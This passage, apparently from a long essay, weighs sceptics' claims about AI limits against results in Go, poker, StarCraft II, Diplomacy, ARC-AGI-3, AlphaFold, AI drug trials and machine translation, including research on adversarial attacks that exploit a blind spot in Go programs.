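The network thus learns to predict the search's results. The next search starts from better predictions and produces better results, which become the next training targets. In *Eric Jang*, an interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel notes that this is very convenient because the search supplies a better answer for every move, so nobody has to work out which of a few hundred moves won the game.

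AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, though on about 5,000 specialised chips. In a hundred games against Stockfish at a minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90 and lost eight. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

AlphaZero's network serves the same purpose as the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus found missing from programs. It does this less well than people do, if human players really consider fewer than a hundred positions. Still, a program running on an ordinary digital computer gained through practice the ability that was supposed to separate people from programs.

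### The revised argument

Sceptics argued either that AlphaGo was narrow or that Go was an easy problem, however hard people find it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told The New York Times that AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, granted that Go has more positions than the universe has atoms. But he said in Vanian (2016), *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*, that Go is still a board game and that human language is far more complex.

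Mitchell was right about the program, but AlphaZero soon showed that her objection applied less broadly than it had seemed. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, notes that the network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Her objection therefore still held for the trained system. But the method could be reused, at least among board games, whereas Deep Blue's chess chips could not have been retrained to play Go.

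This also makes AlphaGo better evidence about the open world than Deep Blue was. The New York Times reporter observed that similar learning methods had produced surprisingly fast progress in recognising speech and faces, so the Go victory probably shared a cause with that progress.

Andrey Kurenkov, an AI researcher, made the most systematic case that the game was easy. In *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* he placed Go among the problems "with every property that makes a learning task easy". It is deterministic, since a move always has the same effect. It is fully observed, since both players see the whole board. The board does not change while a player thinks. Games end, a program can play them cheaply, and the rules say who won. In his view the only hard thing about Go is its number of possible moves. (He also called it "single-agent", an odd description of a two-player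 game, although in self-play one network does supply both sides.)

Tsang's *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compares Go with medical diagnosis. A Go program's input is the contents of the board's 361 points, whereas a doctor must decide which tests to order before there is any input. Each test costs money and may cause discomfort. Accuracy, cost and the patient's wishes conflict, so it is unclear what the best answer would be.

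Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) collected similar doubts from researchers who built such systems. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," said Pedro Domingos, who stressed how hard it is to write down a goal for anything else. Noam Brown, who worked on poker, said that most real strategic situations involve hidden information, which the field had neglected. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, pointed out that all the famous results came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, saw a huge difference between a perfect model of an environment and one a machine has estimated from data.

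The article also included IBM's Watson as a warning that success at a game may not carry over to other work. Watson beat the greatest champion of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, but in 2018 a descendant of it meant to help plan cancer treatment was struggling. IMPALA, a DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari video games and 30 three-dimensional levels, gave a hint in the other direction, because practice at one game seemed to help with others.

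This revised argument is better than the one about intuition because it is specific about which features matter. If those features explain why machines mastered Go, machines should do badly at games that lack them.

### Poker, StarCraft II and Diplomacy

Three games lack different items on the list.

| Feature of Go | Poker | StarCraft II | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No, chance decides the cards | Almost entirely | Yes, but players move simultaneously |
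| Fully observed | No, opponents' cards are hidden | No, players see only areas near their own units and buildings | The board is, private negotiations are not |
| Exact simulator | Yes | Yes | For the board, but not for the people |
| Clear win condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short episodes | Yes | No, often thousands of actions | No, long negotiations over many turns |
| Cheap practice | Yes | Yes, with a large computing budget | Not against people |

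Poker, despite its chance and hidden cards, was the first of these games in which a program beat professionals. In January 2017 Libratus, which Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm built, played four professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas Hold'em for 20 days and finished $1.7 million ahead in chips. It relied on *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program plays against itself and keeps a tally, called regret, of how much better every other action would have done in each situation. It then shifts towards the actions with the most regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. That guarantee does not extend to three or more players, which limited what the match could show, but Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in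 2019.

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. In February 2018 Quanta Magazine called it a game that AI still couldn't beat. By January 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. Those matches were not quite fair, because the program could view every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. A version that had to move the camera too lost a live game to one of the same players.

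DeepMind then gave AlphaStar a camera view, capped how fast it could act, and entered it anonymously in the game's online rankings. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in 2019, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that it ranked above 99.8% of active players, which was still well short of beating everyone. AlphaStar had also begun by imitating recorded human games, because random play in so large a game almost never finds a sensible strategy. Hidden information and long games therefore made the task harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

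Kurenkov had used a similar video game, Dota 2, as his example of a problem that shared most of Go's conveniences but was still "far beyond our grasp right now". In April 2019, OpenAI's program beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, in matches where players could choose from only some of the game's characters.

Diplomacy is the hardest of these cases for a self-taught program. Seven players, each commanding a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and promise each other support. They then reveal their orders all at once, so anyone can break a promise. A program can simulate the armies exactly but not the people, so if it practises only against itself, it may settle on habits of speech and cooperation that no human ally shares.

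Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, learned from records of about 40,000 human games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. One part of the system predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit those plans. In 40 anonymous games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Negotiation rounds lasted five minutes, which left little time for elaborate scheming, and the opponents did not know they were playing a machine, which they might otherwise have tried to confuse.

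These results eliminate about half of the list. Money and better methods could overcome chance, hidden information and long games. But every winning program still had exact rules to practise with and a definite score at the end, as Finn and Domingos had stressed. The conversations in Diplomacy could not be simulated exactly, so the engineers needed many human examples.

### The Go programs' blind spot

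AlphaGo's successors also had a strange weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, on something close to a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a move KataGo failed to predict. The second attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% even when KataGo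 examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Human amateurs beat these attackers easily. The ring attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts learned to use it to win without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

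KataGo's developer had already added hand-made ring positions to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won up to 92% of games, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. Another attacker used an unrelated trick to win 91% of games at moderate search depth. A version of KataGo from May 2024, which had trained against both newer attacks, still lost 56% of games to an attack that used a bigger ring, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

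The researchers then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of games. Its win rate fell as the defender searched more deeply, reaching 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. A different attacker still won 42% of games against a search of 65,536 positions per move.

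The third defence tested whether the design of the neural network causes the weakness. Most Go programs use a network that builds up from small neighbouring patches of the board, which might make rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program with a different design, the vision transformer, but an attacker still beat it with rings in 78% of games. They now suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against an equal that plays the same way may never need to learn what a ring-shaped group is.

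Dreyfus had argued that a machine would lack the human player's sense of when something is in danger. These programs detect danger better than any person in almost every position that arises in normal play, yet they miss one danger that a novice can learn about in a few minutes. People may have similar blind spots that nobody has found, since nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a grandmaster. But a person who loses to the ring trick a few times learns to watch for rings of every size, while the programs learned about particular rings and then lost to slightly different ones.

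The finding counts against the expectation that superhuman play would bring reliable understanding with it, but it does not support the claim that formal domains are easy. Several years of effort failed to remove the weakness, even though Go has exact rules, complete information and unlimited practice.

### Games that a system has never seen

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, cautioned in Quanta Magazine in 2018 against overestimating the significance of these games, adding that "humans are not very good at games". The following year he developed this into a theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and defined intelligence as that ability. With enough practice games, a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill at Go, so that skill alone is weak evidence of how well the system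 would cope with something new.

To measure the second ability, Chollet created a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old solutions should not help. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%.

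*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a version made of small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a handful of keys, and can sometimes click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set.

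The score rewards learning quickly. For each level, the foundation divides a typical successful human's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. A machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person may not finish them all.

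In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The easy first level of a five-level game is worth 6.7% of that game's total, so even the best models mostly failed to complete it efficiently.

Later scores depend on how much a model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI objected in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. The Decoder explained that the setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept that reasoning and had the model condense its older history when it grew long. ARC Prize answered that its official scores use one procedure for everyone, without provider-specific settings. It has since published results from both kinds of setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*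 reports both results for September.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | About three times as high |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted scores for November come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's score there is too high to be the standard one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

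The standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms, and Fable 5.2 leads on it. The adapted scores are better evidence of whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because remembering its own reasoning is a general ability that gives a model no hints about the games. Some setups do contain hints. Researchers built one around a few of the public games, and with it Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 72.56% in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest for purpose-built systems, but for the same reason this is mainly evidence of what skilled engineers can build for a known test.

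ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each new game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. This system is not open to Mitchell's complaint that AlphaGo needed millions of examples and could not handle even a similar game with different rules.

A developer could still have given a model some of this skill by training it on many similar games. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not anyone intended it. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' own numbering of colours without being told it. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but does not rule it out.

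These games are still formal domains. Each has a short list of possible actions, exact rules and a definite way to win, which the player has to discover. Dreyfus's argument about relevance concerned situations with no such list, and his example was ordinary language.

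## Protein structures and drug discovery

The programs that won at Go, poker and StarCraft II all had exact rules to practise with. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had no such rules, because only a laboratory measurement can settle a protein's shape. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) quotes DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis as saying the company started the protein project "roughly the day we came back" from AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

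A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 main kinds, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Biologists can read the sequence easily, but measuring a shape used to take months or years. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed, with a small enzyme, that the sequence alone can determine the shape. So in principle a computer could calculate the shape from physics, but the calculation is far too large for all but the simplest proteins.

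### A closed problem about nature

Protein structure prediction is not strictly a formal domain, since nobody can write down rules that lead from a sequence to its shape in a manageable number of steps. But it is almost as convenient, because the input is always a string of letters, the output is always a list of coordinates, and researchers can calculate a prediction's error by comparing it with a measured structure. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, held more than 180,000 measured structures by 2021.

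This convenience comes partly from leaving out how proteins behave in cells, where they move, bind to other molecules and undergo chemical changes. An entry in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) usually records one snapshot. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, told Mullard in *What does AlphaFold mean for drug discovery?* (2021) that the program returns the structure it rates "the most likely one to appear in PDB".

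Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested protein structure predictions every two years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers send teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still measuring, or have measured but not yet released. Teams have three weeks to reply. The hardest proteins have no detectable relative in the archive of known structures, so a program cannot copy a similar structure.

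DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the 2018 protein structure prediction contest with the best structure for 25 of 43 proteins, but its median error was 6.6 ångströms (Å), and a hydrogen atom is about 1 Å across. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher in the field, wrote afterwards that two more contests at that pace might roughly solve the problem, but he saw no real reason to expect the pace to continue without new ideas. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), an essay by a scientist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, quotes this forecast. DeepMind roughly solved the problem at the next contest, using new ideas.

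### From a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold 2 starts with evolutionary evidence. It searches databases for the sequences of related proteins and lines them up in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

The table contains information about shape because amino acids that touch tend to change together. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may fall apart unless its neighbour becomes smaller. Suppose position 12 is bulky in exactly those proteins where position 80 is small. The two probably touch, even though 67 amino acids separate them in the chain. But they might instead vary together only because both touch position 45. Researchers spent years on statistical methods for telling these cases apart.

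The first part of AlphaFold's neural network, the Evoformer, keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. Each of its 48 blocks uses the two tables to update each other. It also works on positions in threes, because distances in space must be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart, so information about two sides of a triangle helps correct the third.

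The second part converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and turns them. Neighbouring pieces don't have to stay joined during this process, so it can improve every part of the protein at once. It also estimates how reliable each part of its answer is. The program then feeds the result back in and repeats the process, running the whole network four times in total.

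DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures released by April 2018, adjusting the network to reduce the distances between predicted and measured atom positions. The trained network then predicted structures for about 350,000 other sequences. The team mixed the confident predictions with the measured structures and trained a new network from scratch, which was more accurate. Unlike AlphaZero, which could generate its own training data by playing games, AlphaFold depended on decades of experiments by other researchers.

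The contest in 2020, CASP14, measured the remaining error in several ways. Jumper and colleagues report the root-mean-square deviation:

$$\text{r.m.s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^{\,2}}$$

For the protein's backbone, *d* is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid, after a computer has aligned the two structures as closely as possible. Squaring makes large errors count heavily. If 99 atoms are 1 Å off and one is 10 Å off, the result is 1.41 Å. To limit this effect, the researchers scored the best-fitting 95% of each protein.

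| Median error at CASP14 | AlphaFold 2 | Next best group |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

AlphaFold's typical backbone error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 Å. AlphaFold also did well on 3,144 later structures with no close match in its training data, with a median error of 1.46 Å. After the contest, two laboratories found that their results disagreed with AlphaFold's because they had misread their own measurements.

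Chelsea Finn pointed out in 2018 that all the famous results came from settings a computer can simulate perfectly. AlphaFold broke that pattern, so it is better evidence about the open world than AlphaGo was, although natural problems with a large archive of right answers are unusually easy to learn. Little of AlphaFold's method came from Go, since it used neither tree search nor self-play. DeepMind did reuse some of its people, including David Silver of AlphaZero and Oriol Vinyals of AlphaStar, and its experience with neural networks.

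### What AlphaFold left unsolved

AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein but not how the chain folds into it. An early column in Chemistry World complained that the program evades the folding problem instead of solving it. Rothman compares it to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of planets before Newton explained them. People who only need the shape can mostly ignore this limitation, but it matters a good deal for studying diseases in which proteins misfold.

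Many proteins also have floppy stretches that never settle into one shape, so these stretches have no single correct structure to predict. In 2021, AlphaFold predicted the positions of 36% of the amino acids in human proteins with high confidence and another 22% with ordinary confidence. Some of the rest were floppy, and researchers found that low confidence scores helped locate such regions.

Proteins with a stable fold can change shape too, often when a drug binds to them. AlphaFold 2 could not distinguish a protein's active form from its inactive one. The pharmacologist Bryan Roth told Mullard that he had compared predictions with newly measured structures of 20 receptors, of a type that many drugs target. About half the predictions were good, but the rest were not particularly useful, and AlphaFold's confidence scores did not show which were which.

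AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the program's predictions to drug molecules and DNA. Drugs have no evolutionary relatives, so the program lacks its best source of clues about them. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* describes a test in which researchers altered a protein that normally holds a small molecule, ATP, in a pocket. They replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with the smallest kind, which removed what held the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still placed the ATP exactly where it had been. They also placed it in the pocket when the researchers filled the space with bulky amino acids. Like the Go programs that missed rings of stones, these programs had learned something that works on familiar cases but fails on simple, unusual ones.

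Yet the same family of programs has been very useful for designing new proteins, which have no evolutionary history either. Designers can choose simple, stable shapes and use AlphaFold to check whether a proposed sequence should fold as intended. According to the reviewer's essay, this raised the success rate of designed proteins about tenfold within months. A first attempt at designing antibodies failed in 2023, but about two years later four companies reported that roughly 5 to 15% of their designs worked. The success therefore spread beyond the problem CASP had posed, and it was greatest where people could choose an easy version of the new problem.

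### Lowe's prediction

Derek Lowe, a chemist who has long worked in drug discovery, argued in 2021 that progress in predicting protein structures would do little for medicine. In Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, he praised AlphaFold but wrote that ignorance of a protein's structure very rarely holds up a drug project. Chemists test compounds on the purified protein or on living cells, so they can see whether a compound works without knowing the protein's shape. Later they need to know how the body absorbs and breaks down the compound and whether it is toxic, and they can't determine any of this from the target's structure.

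About 85% of drugs that reach human trials fail, by Lowe's figure. He said they fail because researchers chose the wrong target in the body or because the drug did something nobody foresaw.

Lowe's argument is a transfer claim. It is more careful than "it's only a board game" because he named the steps where AlphaFold's success would stop helping. He wrote that AlphaFold was "not (yet)" able to predict how proteins shift around a drug, but he thought algorithms might well do it eventually, so he was not making a ceiling claim.

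Mark Murcko, a co-founder of the drug company Relay Therapeutics, told Mullard that predicting how proteins and drug molecules fit together would change drug discovery "instantly". The chemist Brian Shoichet found it hard to imagine ever having enough data for such predictions, since there are about 10^60 possible small molecules. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of research, thought there might already be enough for some of the more ambitious uses.

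Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021, within Google's parent company Alphabet, to design drugs with AI. In February 2026, the company conceded part of Lowe's argument, writing that understanding structures alone "was not sufficient" for real drug projects. It announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest test cases for predicting how drugs fit proteins. The company also said its estimates of how tightly a drug binds are better than those of the best physics-based methods, and much cheaper. These results support Kohli's view over Shoichet's, although the company has published little about how the system works.

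They do not yet show that Lowe was wrong, because he expected the trouble to come later, in patients. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, Hassabis spoke of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials", and the only results the company mentioned were preclinical, from before any human trial. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the company's total funding at $7.7 billion, so investors evidently expect a lot, but they had no trial results to judge by.

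### AI-discovered drugs in trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in up to 3,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25 to 30% pass phase 3, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

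So of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and about six get through, an even lower success rate than Lowe's figure implies. If AI raised the pass rate in phase 1 from 70% to 90%, about eight would get through. The same 20-point gain in phase 2 instead would raise the number to about ten.

AI-discovered drugs have shown an advantage mostly in safety, which is less valuable than effectiveness because a safe drug may still do nothing for the disease. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that they have tended to pass phase 1 more often than other drugs, but that the advantage might not last. A popular version of the claim, which Delphi Digital's *AI Drug Discovery* repeats with some scorn, puts the pass rate at 80 to 90% for AI-discovered drugs and 47% for traditional ones. The advantage is much smaller when compared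 with the FDA's figure of 70%.

AI-derived drugs have shown no clear advantage in phase 2 so far. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, September 2026) reported on a review in which Andreas Bender and colleagues called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and found that AI-derived drugs were running into the same phase 2 bottleneck as other drugs. Individual failures include Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial. *When Innovation Becomes Narrative* lists two discontinued drugs, one for a tumour disorder and one for a gut infection, from Recursion, a company that built its research around AI.

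No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. Three candidates in or beyond phase 3 show how differently companies use AI.

| Drug and condition | What AI contributed | Results so far | Next result expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Machine learning and physics-based simulation helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | Phase 3: clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
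| Rentosertib, for scarring of the lungs | Generative AI produced both the target and the molecule | Phase 2a: lung capacity up 98 mL on the top dose, down 20 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895, for severe asthma | AI improved an antibody | Phase 3 began in January 2026 | Phase 3 results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is closest to approval, but people dispute whether AI discovered it. Its target was already known, and the research head of Nimbus, the company that found the drug, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes that FDA records don't show whether a company used AI. There is also no agreed standard for the label, so whether a drug counts as AI-discovered depends on who classifies it.

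The dispute matters for Lowe's argument because each drug tests a different part of it. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) cites Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, who thinks the industry is getting good at making keys, but often for the wrong locks. Zasocitinib is a very good molecule for a known target. Chu (2026) reports in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that it beat an approved psoriasis drug in another phase 3 trial. Its approval would show that computation can help make better drugs, which Lowe did not deny.

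Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose a drug's target. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked the drug's target to this kind of scarring before. But the encouraging result comes from a 12-week trial of 71 patients split between several doses and a placebo. The phase 3 trial will follow about 320 patients for a year. If that trial succeeds, AI will have helped at least once with a problem that Lowe called harder than protein structure.

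### Slow trials and wrong predictions

AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2021, and later-stage trials alone can take several years, so nobody should expect many approvals by 2026, even if AI will eventually make drugs much more likely to succeed. Suppose an observer thinks AI is equally likely to double the success rate or leave it unchanged. If the chance of having no approval by now was 90% in the first case and 97% in the second, the lack of approvals lowers the observer's probability of a doubling only from 50% to 48%. That is weak evidence against AI, almost as weak as Deep Blue's victory was as evidence for it.

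Faster design doesn't shorten the trials that follow. As Pearlman (2026) notes in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, a drug found quickly still has to work in the body. The biotech investor Bruce Booth, whose essay Pearlman discusses, believes in AI for biology but expects an abundance of new drug candidates to make the industry's productivity problems worse.

Clinical trials can be slow however good the AI system is. Even a perfect drug for a disease that takes years to progress would need a trial lasting years, and Shaywitz points out that no amount of computing can speed up the disease. But the length of a trial doesn't explain why a drug fails. A system that modeled the disease well enough would rarely propose a drug that didn't work, so failures in phase 2 are evidence of a limit in today's systems.

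Whether they count against future ones depends on the cause. Koller thinks researchers have not yet measured enough human biology for even a very clever AI to find cures in what they know. If that is right, better data would raise the success rate without a different kind of machine, though collecting the data would also take time.

Phase 2 pass rates can show sooner than approvals whether AI is getting better at drug discovery. If AI-discovered drugs passed half the time instead of a third, 30 completed trials would produce about 15 successes instead of ten. If the true pass rate were still a third, 15 or more successes would occur only about 4% of the time. AI-discovered drugs would have to be compared with drugs aimed at similar targets, because a company can also raise its pass rate by working only on targets that other companies have already shown to matter.

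## Language

Translation was one of the first uses proposed for computers, and sceptics soon made it their main example of a task that isn't formal. Unlike the legal moves in a chess position, the meaning of a sentence isn't settled by a set of rules, and it can depend on who said it, to whom and why. Dreyfus's 1965 table listed natural-language translation among the activities that were "totally intractable" for digital computers. Success at translation would therefore count directly against the ceiling claim, whereas a win at chess or Go could not.

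### The box in the pen

In June 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person spending more than half his working time on machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending about $3 million a year. Many of these workers hoped that computers would translate as well as a professional, with no human help. Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, thought he could almost prove that this was unattainable.

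Bar-Hillel's near-proof, an appendix called *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), uses a short story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the enclosure, which any competent reader of English does without noticing the ambiguity.

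Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands those words. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are nearby will translate "pen" the same way in both. A person knows that an inkstand or a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen.

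Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine this knowledge too. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference at the right moment.

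The chairs are a weak example of the difficulty, because one rule for comparing numbers yields all the infinitely many facts about them. Deciding when to use a fact is harder. A program that stored every object's size would still need a way to determine, when it reached the word "pen", that it should look up sizes rather than colours or prices.

Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers felt closer to success than they were. Suppose a program starts with tens of thousands of possible English versions of a 20-word Russian sentence and narrows them down until only four words are in doubt, with three possible translations each. That leaves 81 versions, so the program has eliminated more than 99% of the original ones. But the four remaining words are the hard ones, and he expected translating them to take many times the effort of all the rest.

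In his main report, Bar-Hillel made one exception, writing that only machines that could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever consistently translate well. This seems to conflict with his phrase "no existing or imaginable program", unless he thought of a learning machine as something more than a program. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote more bluntly that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators, though he allowed that a radical change of approach might end the field's impasse.

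### A circle of words and contexts

Dreyfus quoted the box-in-the-pen argument at length and added one of his own. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists largely of other words whose meanings depend partly on that word. "Box" can also mean an evergreen shrub, and a reader who took it that way might picture a pen for sheep. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to give every word a definite meaning before it could give any word one, so it could never start. People avoid the circle by leaving each word a little vague and making it only as precise as the situation requires.

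Two unknowns can depend on each other and still have a solution, however. Take the equations

$$x = 1 + \frac{y}{2}, \qquad y = 1 + \frac{x}{2}.$$

A computer can solve a problem in which two unknowns depend on each other by starting with a guess and refining it. If *x* = 1 + *y*/2 and *y* = 1 + *x*/2, the guess *y* = 0 gives *x* = 1, then *y* = 1.5, then *x* = 1.75, and so on towards the answer, in which both are 2. A program can treat words in the same way, by starting with rough probabilities for each word's possible meanings and using them to revise the probabilities for the other words. Dreyfus thought the circular dependence between words was a problem for all digital computers, but it is a problem only for programs that must settle each word's meaning for good before considering the next.

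### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Half a century after Bar-Hillel's paper, a group of AI researchers turned his kind of example into a test. They based it on a sentence from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis, in which city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If only the word "feared" is changed, to "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators.

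Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in a 2011 paper, and Ernest Davis wrote most of the sentences. An expanded version of the paper, *The Winograd Schema Challenge* by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, sets out the rules. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the most famous schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it's too big" or, in the other version, "too small". The machine sees one sentence of each pair, chosen at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to.

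This design rules out many tricks. A program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. The designers also banned pairs that word association could solve. They rejected a pair in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. In a pair about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus, they changed the racecar to a delivery truck, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

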